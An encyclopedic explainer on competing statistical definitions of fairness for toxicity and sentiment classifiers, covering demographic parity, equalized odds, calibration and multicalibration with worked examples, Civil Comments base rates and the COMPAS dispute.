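# Competing definitions of fairness for text classifiers, and why they cannot all hold at once

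## What text classifiers do and which groups fairness is about

Text classifiers are programs that sort text into categories. Websites use toxicity classifiers to find abusive comments, and companies use sentiment classifiers to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Researchers have proposed several precise definitions of what it means for a classifier to treat social groups fairly. One requires it to flag every group's texts equally often. Others require that it make errors equally often for every group, that its scores mean the same for every group, or that it give the same output whichever group a sentence mentions. But labels such as "toxic" apply more often to the texts connected with some groups than with others, and when they do, no classifier that is informative but imperfect can meet all of these requirements.

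### From a text to a decision

Most text classifiers learn from examples. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, trained a toxicity classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Human raters had marked each comment as toxic or not, where "toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it would probably drive someone out of the discussion. Researchers call the raters' answer the label and treat it as correct, although this assumption has problems. Training adjusts the program until its output for each comment is close to the label. The program then gives each new comment a score between 0 and 1, and a high score means that the comment resembles those the raters marked as toxic. A sentiment classifier works the same way but learns from judgments of how positive or negative a text is.

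The most widely used toxicity classifier has been Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered free since 2017. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service's last day is December 31, 2026. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 241 papers that used or studied the service, and warn against reading too much into its scores. A score of 0.8 does not mean a comment is severe or that 80% of people would object to it. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic and half benign, unlike a real forum. Suppose the scores were exactly right on that collection, so that four in five comments scored 0.8 were toxic. On a forum where 8% of all comments are toxic, only about one in four comments with that score would be toxic.

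Some newer moderation systems, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, are language models that take a written policy along with the text, so whoever writes the policy decides what counts as harmful. One can still count their mistakes by comparing their outputs with human labels.

To flag texts by their scores, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which a text is flagged. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often picked a value such as 0.7 ad hoc and did not report it. Somebody also has to choose what happens to flagged texts, and this can change whom a faulty score harms. Dixon and colleagues imagine a model that scores every comment containing the word "gay" above the threshold. If a website deletes flagged comments, the fault harms people who want to use the word. If moderators review flagged comments first and publish each one as they approve it, comments with the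 word appear sooner and everyone else waits longer. If the moderators publish the whole batch together, the fault may harm no author.

The standard way to count a classifier's mistakes is a table with four cells. Take an invented example of 1,000 comments, 100 of them toxic:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

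The base rate is the share of comments that are toxic, 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of benign comments that the classifier wrongly flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of toxic comments that it misses, 20 out of 100, or 20%, so the true positive rate is 80%. Of the 125 flags, 80 are correct, or 64%.

The 45 wrongly flagged comments are 5% of the 900 benign comments but 36% of all flagged comments. People who write harmless comments will care about the 5%, while a moderator who works through the flags will notice the 36%. Much of the disagreement over fairness is between people who divide the same mistakes by different totals.

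Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With a higher threshold, the same classifier might flag 60 of the toxic comments and 18 of the benign ones. The false positive rate would fall to 2% and the share of correct flags would rise to 77%, but the false negative rate would double to 40%. Unless the scores completely separate toxic from benign comments, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

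To study fairness, researchers make a table like this for each group and compare the figures. They first have to decide which comments belong to which group.

### People mentioned, people writing and people reading

Unlike a defendant or a job applicant, a comment has no race or sex of its own. It can be connected with a group because it mentions the group's members, or because one of them wrote it or reads it. A classifier's performance can look quite different depending on which connection one examines.

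Most research on toxicity classifiers concerns the people mentioned in the text. Dixon and colleagues noticed that early versions of their model gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". They traced the problem to the training data, where the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. In their test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. At that rate, about 58% (six times 9.6%) of the comments containing the word were toxic, and the model had learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. The researchers concentrated on identity terms, words that name a social group, partly because information about authors and readers is often unavailable, whereas anyone can search a text for a word.

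The evidence about authors comes largely from studies of dialect. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) review several in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. In a 2019 study, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English, or if their authors identified as African American. In a 2021 study, many accounts of prominent American drag queens received higher toxicity scores than those of white nationalists, apparently because the measure treated playful insults between friends as hostile. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested the freely available model toxic-bert and found that its scores for African American English averaged 1.8 times those for Standard American English. The number of extra flags this gap produces depends on the score at which text is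 flagged.

When a classifier misses an attack, readers are exposed to it, and they may belong to the group under attack. Wrongly flagging a comment instead affects its author, who may be shut out of the discussion. Some readers also influence the classifier as the raters who supply its labels, and their beliefs can affect how they label. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic.

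A classifier can be biased against the people who write a text even if it treats the people mentioned in it fairly, so an audit that checks only identity terms can miss bias. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, trained classifiers on tweets and tested several methods for removing bias. One method kept only the third of the training tweets that were hard or ambiguous for a model, on the theory that easy tweets taught crude associations between words and labels. An ordinary classifier wrongly flagged about 10% of the benign tweets that contained neutral identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim". Classifiers trained on the hard or ambiguous tweets made this mistake less often and performed about as well overall, but they still flagged tweets in African American English disproportionately. Even when a method reduced dialect bias,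 classifiers still tended to rate tweets by Black authors as more toxic than tweets by white authors.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier work that found a similar split in large language models, which expressed comparatively favourable stereotypes about African Americans when a prompt mentioned race explicitly but made negative judgments when only the dialect suggested it.

### Civil Comments and its base rates

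Much of what researchers know about fairness across the groups that texts mention comes from one dataset, Civil Comments, named after the commenting platform its texts came from. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* to test for bias on real comments, since earlier tests had relied heavily on artificial sentences made by inserting identity terms into templates. It contains about 1.8 million comments with toxicity labels. For some 450,000 of them, raters also recorded which genders, sexual orientations, religions, races and disabilities the comment referred to. The raters caught references that a word search would miss, such as "same-sex marriage".

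The share of toxic comments varies a great deal with the group mentioned:

| Group mentioned | Share toxic | Number of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexual | 28.38% | 10,997 |
| Heterosexual | 22.77% | 1,291 |
| Transgender | 21.29% | 2,499 |
| Male | 15.03% | 44,484 |
| Female | 13.68% | 53,429 |
| All comments | 8.00% | 1,804,875 |

These base rates describe comments about people, not how those people behave. Gay people are frequent targets of abuse online, which probably accounts for much of the 28.38%. It cannot be the whole explanation, though, because comments that mention heterosexual people are toxic almost as often, at 22.77%. Arguments about sexual orientation may be heated whichever orientation comes up. The figures also describe this collection better than the internet at large, because Borkan and colleagues used earlier models to preselect some of the comments for identity labelling,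 so that raters would see enough that mentioned a group.

If every group had the same base rate, a single classifier could in principle satisfy all the main statistical criteria for fairness at once. But with base rates of 28% and 14%, even a classifier that made no mistakes would flag comments about gay people twice as often as comments about women. People will disagree about whether that is unfair, since every flag would be correct.

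### Where the dispute came from

The debate over how to define fairness is older than text classifiers. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by larger employers and by universities that took federal money, and people soon asked whether hiring and admission tests broke the new law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the research that followed. T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, called a test biased against a group if a single prediction line fitted to everybody consistently overestimated or underestimated that group's later results. Robert Thorndike objected that when groups had different base rates, a test could meet Cleary's criterion and still make different errors for each. He proposed instead that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in every group. In 1971 Richard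 Darlington expressed both rules in one notation and proved that they could not both hold unless the test predicted perfectly or success was unrelated to group membership. Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, and by 1976 Petersen and Novick had considered making both error rates equal. Research then nearly stopped. Researchers had come to think that each criterion reflected a set of values and that statistics could not show which to choose. Cole wrote in 2001 that there had been "no broad technical solutions".

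The dispute revived in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that gives US courts a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported that it wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* covers 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida. Its tables have the same four cells as a table of comments, with a medium or high score as the flag and a new arrest within two years as the label. The false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, while the false negative rate was lower for Black defendants, at 28% compared with 48%. The developer, Northpointe, rejected the charge of bias in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that the score was calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the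 same rate, whatever their race. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, defended the score on similar grounds, using standards from educational testing, and found that 75% of high-risk Black defendants and 73% of high-risk white defendants were arrested again. They also objected that ProPublica had counted medium scores as flags. When they counted only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, which made the gap smaller in percentage points but larger as a ratio. Both sides' figures could be correct. In ProPublica's own tables the flags were right about equally often, 63% of the time for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, while the base rates were 51% and 39%. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues then proved, as Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) recount in *The Pokémon Theorem*, that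 when base rates differ, only a score that predicts perfectly can be calibrated within each group and also have equal error rates.

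## Equal flagging rates and equal error rates

ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS concerned error rates, and to calculate those one must know which decisions were wrong. The simplest fairness criterion needs no such knowledge. Demographic parity, also called independence, requires a classifier to flag every group's texts at the same rate. For any two groups a and b:

P(flagged | group a) = P(flagged | group b)

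Here P(flagged | group a) means the share of group a's texts, usually the comments that mention it, that the classifier flags.

Demographic parity requires a classifier to flag comments about gay people at the same rate as comments about anyone else, but it doesn't restrict which comments are flagged. A classifier can meet the criterion by flagging toxic comments about one group and harmless comments about another, as long as it flags the same share of comments about each. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat this objection from earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, and add that the problem can arise by accident when a group has little training data.

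Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020) report an extreme case in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*. They trained a classifier on comments selected so that most of those about LGBTQ people were toxic. They then tested it on comments selected the opposite way, so that 10% of those about LGBTQ people were toxic, compared with 90% of the rest. The classifier nearly satisfied demographic parity, because it flagged the two groups of comments at rates only 2.3 percentage points apart. But its false positive and false negative rates differed between the groups by an average of 38 points.

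Demographic parity also forces errors when base rates differ. Take 1,000 comments about gay people, 284 of them toxic, as in Civil Comments, and 1,000 comments about a second group, 80 of them toxic, which matches the 8% rate across the whole dataset. Suppose a system flags 12% of each group and ranks every toxic comment above every benign one. In the first group, all 120 flags are correct, but the system misses 164 toxic comments, or 58%. In the second group, it flags all 80 toxic comments and then has to flag 40 benign ones to reach 12%, so a third of its flags are wrong. A real classifier would do worse because its ranking would be imperfect.

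Even with a perfect ranking, choosing a different common rate only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other. If the system flags 8% of each group, it makes no mistakes in the second but misses 72% of the toxic comments in the first. If it flags 28.4% of each, it catches every toxic comment, but 72% of its flags in the second group are wrong. At every common rate from 8% to 28.4%, it makes 204 mistakes in the 2,000 comments.

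A classifier that made no mistakes would therefore violate demographic parity. This counts against the criterion only if the labels are right. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, consider demographic parity suitable where the true label is unavailable or unreliable. If raters tend to mark harmless comments about gay people as toxic, a classifier that matches their labels perfectly reproduces their prejudice, and equal flagging rates would limit the damage.

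Researchers still use demographic parity to compare toxicity classifiers. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) applies it to 56 language models that judged 2,000 comments from Civil Comments, half mentioning Black people and half mentioning white people. One model from 2022 had a gap in flagging rates of 1 percentage point, but it was right only 29.7% of the time. Because 29.4% of the comments were toxic, a program that called every comment toxic would have been right about as often.

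### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

Hardt and colleagues proposed two criteria that take the labels into account. The stricter one, equalized odds, requires every group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate:

P(flagged | toxic, group a) = P(flagged | toxic, group b)

P(flagged | benign, group a) = P(flagged | benign, group b)

The version of equal error rates for scores, also called separation, requires that toxic comments have the same distribution of scores in every group, and that benign comments do too. Any single threshold then gives every group the same error rates.

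Under equalized odds, the classifier wrongly flags the same share of harmless comments, and catches the same share of toxic ones, whichever group the comments mention. But these error rates can be equally bad for every group, and the classifier can still flag comments about some groups more often. Suppose it catches 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones in both of the groups above. It then flags 263 of the 1,000 comments about gay people but only 110 of the other 1,000.

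A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds, because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group. Hardt and colleagues count this as a major advantage over demographic parity, since work on accuracy and work on fairness then have the same goal. But the advantage depends on the labels being reliable. Borkan and colleagues, whose definition of bias in toxicity models is close to equalized odds, acknowledge that this is a significant assumption and that it sometimes fails.

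The weaker criterion, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates:

P(flagged | toxic, group a) = P(flagged | toxic, group b)

Hardt and colleagues were thinking of decisions such as lending, where the positive label is a good one. There, equal opportunity means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting it, whatever their group. In moderation the positive label is "toxic", so the criterion protects the targets of abuse but not authors. A classifier could satisfy it while wrongly flagging 2% of benign comments about women and 30% of benign comments about gay people. Protecting authors requires equal false positive rates instead, which Grazioso and colleagues call predictive equality.

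Toxicity researchers often report the two halves of equalized odds separately because they correspond to different harms. Unequal false positive rates mean that a platform silences harmless speech about some groups more than others, and unequal true positive rates mean that it protects some groups less well from abuse. In *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) measured each disparity across the genders and sexual orientations mentioned in comments by adding up the distances between the groups' rates and the overall rate. An ordinary classifier scored 0.197 for false positives and 0.311 for true positives. After training with a method designed to keep a classifier's output stable when words are replaced with similar ones, the scores fell to 0.005 and 0.179. The disparity in silencing almost disappeared, while more than half of the disparity in protection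 remained. The combined score, which fell from 0.508 to 0.184, doesn't show this difference. These measures also don't show how many mistakes a classifier makes. As Pruksachatkun and colleagues point out, a classifier that catches no toxic comments has no disparity in true positive rates.

### Equalising error rates after training

Hardt and colleagues also showed how to meet their criteria without retraining the classifier. Their method needs a sample of cases with known scores, labels and groups. For each group, they plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The resulting curve, called an ROC curve, shows every combination of the two rates that a single threshold can give.

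Equal opportunity is easier to achieve than equalized odds because it requires only that the groups' true positive rates match, which can be done by setting a separate threshold for each group. Equalized odds also requires the false positive rates to match, and separate thresholds can achieve both only where the groups' ROC curves meet. The curves may meet only at the extremes, where the classifier flags everything or nothing.

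Where the curves do not meet, Hardt and colleagues make some decisions at random. Suppose that, for comments about women, a low threshold catches 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones, while a high threshold catches 60% and wrongly flags 2%. The classifier is less accurate on comments about gay people, where a suitable threshold catches 70% and wrongly flags 3.5%. No single threshold for comments about women gives both of those rates, because one that wrongly flags 3.5% catches, say, 74%. The system therefore flags every comment about women that scores above the high threshold and gives each one that scores between the two thresholds a 50% chance of being flagged. It then catches 70% of the toxic comments about women and wrongly flags 3.5% of the benign ones, the same rates as for comments about gay people.

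The coin toss gives women less protection than a single threshold would have, and gay people gain nothing from it. The method generally has this effect because the group on which the classifier performs worst limits the best available combination of error rates, and randomizing decisions lowers its performance on the other groups to that level.

Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They imagined a lender who profits only from applicants with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, and compared its profits with the most it could earn by choosing a threshold for each racial group freely:

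| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

They see the loss as a useful incentive, because the lender can recover some of it by improving its predictions for the groups it currently predicts badly. They recommend their adjustment only when better data and features are no longer an option. The incentive argument is weaker for moderation, where much of the harm from additional mistakes falls on authors and readers.

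The method also requires the system to know the group when it makes a decision. A lender may have a record of an applicant's race, but a platform has to work out from the text which groups a comment mentions. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) had language models estimate both the label and the group, then trained a small classifier on the estimates. They tested this on Civil Comments, aiming to equalise false positive rates across the religions mentioned. Leaving out the estimates of religion did not make the results worse there, but leaving out the group generally did on two datasets for predicting people's incomes.

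Even when the group is known, separate thresholds mean that a comment with a given score may be kept if it mentions one group and removed if it mentions another. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe this as a conflict with the principle that similar individuals should be treated similarly. With randomised thresholds, even two comments that have the same score and mention the same group can be treated differently. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, also mix group thresholds at random, but choose the mixture that changes as few of the original decisions as possible.

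Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, tried separate thresholds on Civil Comments and found that they did little good. The classifier's overall error rate was 19.9 percentage points higher for comments mentioning white people than for comments mentioning no group, and new thresholds reduced the gap only to 19.7 points. For comments mentioning Muslims, the gap grew from 9.3 to 11.2 points. Surana attributes this to some benign comments scoring as high as truly toxic ones, so that no threshold could separate them. Surana chose thresholds to equalise the overall error rate, which combines both kinds of mistake, so the experiment does not directly test Hardt and colleagues' method. The test set also had fewer than 300 comments mentioning each of these two groups.

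### What error rates cannot reveal

Demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity depend only on each case's group, its label and the classifier's output. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" (others call them "observational") and proved that no such criterion can always distinguish a score that uses group membership in a troubling way from one that does not use it at all.

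Their proof compares two imaginary situations. We can picture each as lending to two groups of equal size, where 88% of one group and 12% of the other would repay.

In one situation, the lender knows each applicant's group and financial record. The record depends on whether the person will repay, and is otherwise unrelated to the group. Because the groups repay at such different rates, the most accurate score adds 1 to the record for members of the group that repays more often and subtracts 1 for members of the other. Two applicants from different groups with identical records therefore receive different scores, which looks like profiling.

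In the other situation, the chance of repayment depends only on wealth, and one group is wealthier. The most accurate score uses wealth alone, so the lender doesn't need to know an applicant's group.

Hardt and colleagues then choose the numbers so that wealth in the second situation has the same distribution within each group as the adjusted record in the first, and the same relation to repayment. A table listing everyone's group, score and outcome would have the same statistics in both cases. Any test based on such a table must therefore give the same result for both scores, although many people would object only to the one with the bonus. Neither score satisfies equalized odds, and to satisfy it the lender must subtract the group adjustment from the score. This removes the profiling in the first situation, but in the second it means that equally wealthy people receive different scores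 because of their group.

A similar ambiguity can arise in moderation. Comments about gay people may receive high scores because a classifier treats the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity, or because more of those comments contain insults. Error rates alone, whether equal or not, cannot show which is happening. That requires knowing what in the text produced the score, and Hardt and colleagues show that even data on the individual features is not enough without some understanding of what the features mean or what causes what. They recommend using their criteria to find problems to investigate, and warn against treating the results as proof that a system is fair or unfair.

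### More than two labels or groups

Many moderation systems choose among several labels, such as "benign", "insult" and "threat". Demographic parity then requires every group to receive each label at the same rate. Equalized odds requires each kind of confusion to be equally common across groups. For example, the system must mistake threats for insults equally often whichever group they target. Equal opportunity has no direct equivalent, because no single label is the positive one. As a substitute, Grazioso and colleagues require that, for each label, the system correctly identify the same share of that label's texts in every group.

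The corrections also depend on the number of labels. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) confirms that with two labels, the most accurate classifier that satisfies such a criterion still applies thresholds to its scores. With more labels, one can adjust the labels' scores before choosing a label.

With several labels and groups, researchers usually report the largest gap between any two groups on any label. A common shortcut is to compare one label against all the rest, but this can hide large gaps. In a three-label task about income and education, Grazioso and colleagues found that the rate at which a classifier assigned one of the labels differed by 0.32 between men and women. When they compared a different label against the rest, the gap was only 0.05. Checking all three labels in turn would have revealed the larger gap.

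Groups can also overlap. A classifier may have equal error rates for Black and white people, and for women and men, but much higher error rates for Black women, a problem that Kearns and colleagues named "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018. Checking every combination of groups soon leaves too few texts in each to estimate error rates reliably. To limit this problem, Xian and colleagues gave less weight to small combinations of religions in Civil Comments. Even single groups can be too small. In Surana's test set of 20,000 comments, four of the eight groups examined had fewer than 50 toxic comments each, too few for a stable estimate of how often the classifier would miss attacks on them.

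## Scores that mean the same thing for every group

Equalized odds starts from the label: of the comments that are truly benign, how many did the classifier flag? A moderator has to reason in the other direction, from a score to the chance that the comment is toxic. Calibration within groups requires the score to equal that chance, whichever group the comment mentions. For every group a and every score s:

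P(toxic | score = s, group a) = s

Of 100 comments about women that score 0.6, about 60 should be toxic, and the same should hold for 100 comments about gay people.

Sufficiency is a weaker condition. Equal scores must carry equal chances in every group, but the chance need not match the number:

P(toxic | score = s, group a) = P(toxic | score = s, group b)

In other words, once you know the score, learning which group the comment mentions tells you nothing more about the label.

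Perspective's scores are not calibrated in this sense. *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020) checked them on 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 UK election, each labelled by a majority vote of five annotators. A tweet that scored about 0.7 had only about a 20% chance of being toxic.

If a score of 0.7 means a 20% chance of toxicity for every group, the score is sufficient, and any miscalibration is easily corrected with one curve that converts each score into the observed chance for all groups. Vidgen and colleagues fitted such a curve, and on tweets they had held back, the mean squared difference between score and label fell from 0.25 to 0.06. But if 0.7 means 20% for tweets about men and 40% for tweets about women, no single curve can be right for both. The corrected scores can also only be as accurate as the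 labels used to fit the curve. Individual annotators labeled anywhere from 12 to 103 of the 1,000 tweets toxic, so each would have produced a different curve.

### Correct flags and correct scores

Predictive parity applies the same idea to flags. It requires the share of flagged texts that are truly toxic to be the same for every group:

P(toxic | flagged, group a) = P(toxic | flagged, group b)

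The 63% and 59% in ProPublica's tables are figures of this kind. Predictive parity can hold without calibration, and calibration without predictive parity. Suppose that two classifiers, X and Y, flag everything above 0.5, and that flagged comments always score either 0.6 or 0.9:

| Classifier and group mentioned | Toxic at 0.6 | Toxic at 0.9 | Toxic among all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, women | 180 of 300 (60%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 270 of 400 (67.5%) |
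| X, gay people | 60 of 100 (60%) | 270 of 300 (90%) | 330 of 400 (82.5%) |
| Y, women | 120 of 200 (60%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 300 of 400 (75%) |
| Y, gay people | 150 of 200 (75%) | 150 of 200 (75%) | 300 of 400 (75%) |

The flagged scores from X are calibrated for both groups, but its flags are correct more often for comments about gay people, because more of those comments score 0.9. Y's flags are correct equally often for both groups, but for comments about gay people, a flag at 0.9 is no more likely to be correct than one at 0.6. Predictive parity also depends on the threshold. If the platform raised it to 0.8, X would satisfy predictive parity, with 90% of flags correct in each group.

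Researchers do not use these names consistently. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (Souverain and Égré, 2024) uses "calibration" to mean that, at the same threshold, the same share of flags is correct in every group, while other authors use it to mean sufficiency. A claim that a system is calibrated for every group can therefore mean any of three things.

Predictive parity may be enough for a platform that acts only on flags, but a moderator who sees "0.85 toxic" needs the score to mean the same thing for every group. Suppose 60% of comments about Muslims with that score are toxic, compared with 85% of other comments with the same score. A moderator who trusts the score will remove 40 harmless comments out of every 100 about Muslims, compared with 15 out of every 100 others. A moderator who knows about the discrepancy can correct for it only by reading the score differently when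 a comment mentions Muslims. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) make this point about judges in *On Fairness and Calibration*, where they argue that an uncalibrated risk score would give judges an incentive to take a defendant's race into account. They add that calibration cannot stop a biased reader from treating equal scores differently.

Researchers can also add up calibrated scores to estimate how many tweets are toxic, without choosing a threshold. If 50 tweets each have a 20% chance of being toxic, about 10 of them probably are. If the scores are too high for one group, the estimate for that group will be too high.

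### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error. One sorts the comments into bins by score, compares the average score in each bin with the share that is toxic, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = sum over bins of (comments in bin ÷ all comments) × |share toxic − average score|

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 comments have low scores averaging 0.05, and 4% of them are toxic. Another 200 have scores averaging 0.40, and 50% are toxic. The last 100 have scores averaging 0.85, and 65% are toxic. The error weights the gap between average score and toxic rate in each range by that range's share of the comments, so it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.047. The middle scores are too low and the high ones too high, but both gaps add to the error.

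A low overall error is weak evidence of a low error on a rare group, because common kinds of comment dominate the average. Surana found that a toxicity classifier had an overall error of 0.013 but a larger error on each of eight identity groups. However, small samples inflate this measure, and the largest of those groups had only 566 comments.

The reason is that chance alone creates gaps, and the absolute value prevents gaps in opposite directions from cancelling. If a perfectly calibrated classifier scores every comment in a bin at 0.3, the toxic share will typically miss 30% by about 1 percentage point when the bin holds 1,000 comments, and by about 11 points when it holds 10. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, warn that a researcher who compares a large group with a small one may therefore find a disparity that does not exist.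 They use an estimate that subtracts the expected effect of chance and adapts the number of bins to the data. Even so, with 4,652 records of young offenders in Catalonia, they found the uncertainty for small groups too great to say whether the model was fair. In their second study, of depression risk, validation and test data from about 240,000 people were enough to show that some groups had clearly worse calibration than others.

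Estimates of calibration error also depend on how scores are binned. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports less bias in the estimate when bins hold equal numbers of cases than when they have equal width. In *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, the two methods ranked 1,248 group-level results almost identically, although individual values differed by as much as 0.069. This agreement does not rule out small-sample bias, which can raise both estimates.

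In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) measure calibration error without using bins. They find the range of scores over which labels and scores diverge most, then compare that divergence with the variation expected by chance. An error of 0.05 might be 20 times the chance variation in a large group but only twice the chance variation in a small one, where the error could be due to luck.

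### What training for accuracy does

Training a classifier only for accuracy may also make it approximately calibrated within groups. Training reduces a loss, such as the squared difference between score and label. Suppose that only half of the comments about Muslims that score 0.8 are toxic. Lowering their scores to 0.5 would cut the average squared error on them from 0.34 to 0.25. If a classifier's loss is already close to the minimum, few such improvements can remain.

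Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, turned this into a theorem. Call the excess loss the difference between a classifier's loss and that of the best possible score, one that uses both the text and the group. For squared loss:

average calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(excess loss)

The same limit applies to the sufficiency gap, the average difference between the chance of a positive label at a given score overall and the chance at that score within a group. An excess loss of 0.0001 guarantees that neither gap exceeds 0.04. For a single group with a share p of the data, the limit is 2 × √(excess loss ÷ p). If the group accounts for 1% of comments, the same excess loss allows a gap of up to 0.2, because large mistakes on a rare group barely affect the overall loss.

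Training a classifier for accuracy also moves it away from equalized odds when base rates differ. Liu and colleagues measure the separation gap by finding how far each group's average score for toxic comments lies from the average for all toxic comments, doing the same for benign comments, and averaging the distances. For the best possible score, the gap is at least the average distance of the groups' base rates from the overall rate, multiplied by the share of the variation in labels that the score cannot explain. For example, if two groups have equal numbers of comments and base rates of 28.4% and 8%, each rate is 10.2 points from the overall rate. If the best score leaves half the variation unexplained, the gap is at least 0.102 × 0.5 = 0.051. The gap can be zero only if the base rates match or the labels are perfectly predictable.

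When Liu and colleagues trained models to predict income from census records, adding training examples shrank the sufficiency gap but not the separation gap. Leaving race and sex out of the data made calibration only slightly worse.

The tendency towards calibration requires a model flexible enough to come close to the best score, enough training examples, and features that roughly reveal the group. Text classifiers usually meet the last condition for groups that a comment mentions, since the mention is in the text. They are less certain to have enough examples for groups that comments rarely mention. The guarantee also covers only comments like those on which the loss is low, so a classifier that is calibrated on news comments may not be calibrated on election tweets.

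Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is an appropriate standard of fairness only where one would expect unconstrained machine learning to be fair, given enough data. They do not treat their result as a defence of ordinary training.

### Calibrated scores that ignore the text

Calibration is too weak to be the only requirement. In the earlier example, 284 of the 1,000 comments about gay people are toxic, as are 80 of the 1,000 comments about a second group. A system that gives every comment about gay people a score of 0.284 and every other comment 0.08 is perfectly calibrated, because each score matches the share of toxic comments in that group. Yet it ignores everything in the text except which group the comment is about. With a threshold of 0.2, it flags all the comments about gay people, including 716 harmless ones, and misses all 80 toxic comments about the other group.

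A less extreme version could arise through neglect. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) imagine a lender that puts effort into distinguishing good borrowers from bad ones in most places, but whose algorithm assigns everyone in one poor community the same low probability of repayment. That probability is correct on average for the community, but members who would repay are still denied loans.

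Petersen and colleagues therefore ask for a second property, that the score separate positive from negative cases about equally well in each group. One measure of this is the chance that a random toxic comment outscores a random benign one, counting ties as half. The base-rate system scores 50% within each group, the same as random guessing. Neither property guarantees the other. A classifier that gave every benign comment 0.49 and every toxic one 0.51 would separate them perfectly, but its scores would be useless as probabilities.

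### Calibration on many overlapping groups

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead strengthen calibration. Multicalibration requires a score to be approximately calibrated on every subgroup in a large collection of subgroups that may overlap. The collection might contain every group defined by combining up to four attributes, including attributes unrelated to identity. Suppose that comments in which gay people describe their own lives are toxic 5% of the time, and comments that combine the word "gay" with an insult are toxic 90% of the time. If both subgroups are in the collection, giving every comment a score of 0.284 violates multicalibration because the score is far from the toxicity rate in each subgroup.

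The collection cannot include every possible subgroup, since that would require perfect prediction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit it to sufficiently large subgroups that a simple computation can pick out from the data. Their algorithm searches for a subgroup and a score level at which the average prediction is off by more than a chosen tolerance, shifts those predictions towards the observed rate, and searches again. Each correction reduces the squared error, so the process must end. For the same reason, multicalibration sacrifices little accuracy, unlike criteria that require equal error rates.

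Multicalibration requires extra data and computing time. The number of labelled examples that suffices for its guarantee grows slowly with the number of subgroups but steeply with precision. Halving the tolerance multiplies that number by about 45. The running time generally grows with the number of subgroups. Multicalibration also does not correct prejudiced labels, and it cannot protect people whom the available data does not distinguish. If no feature separates friendly teasing from abuse, the two can receive the same score.

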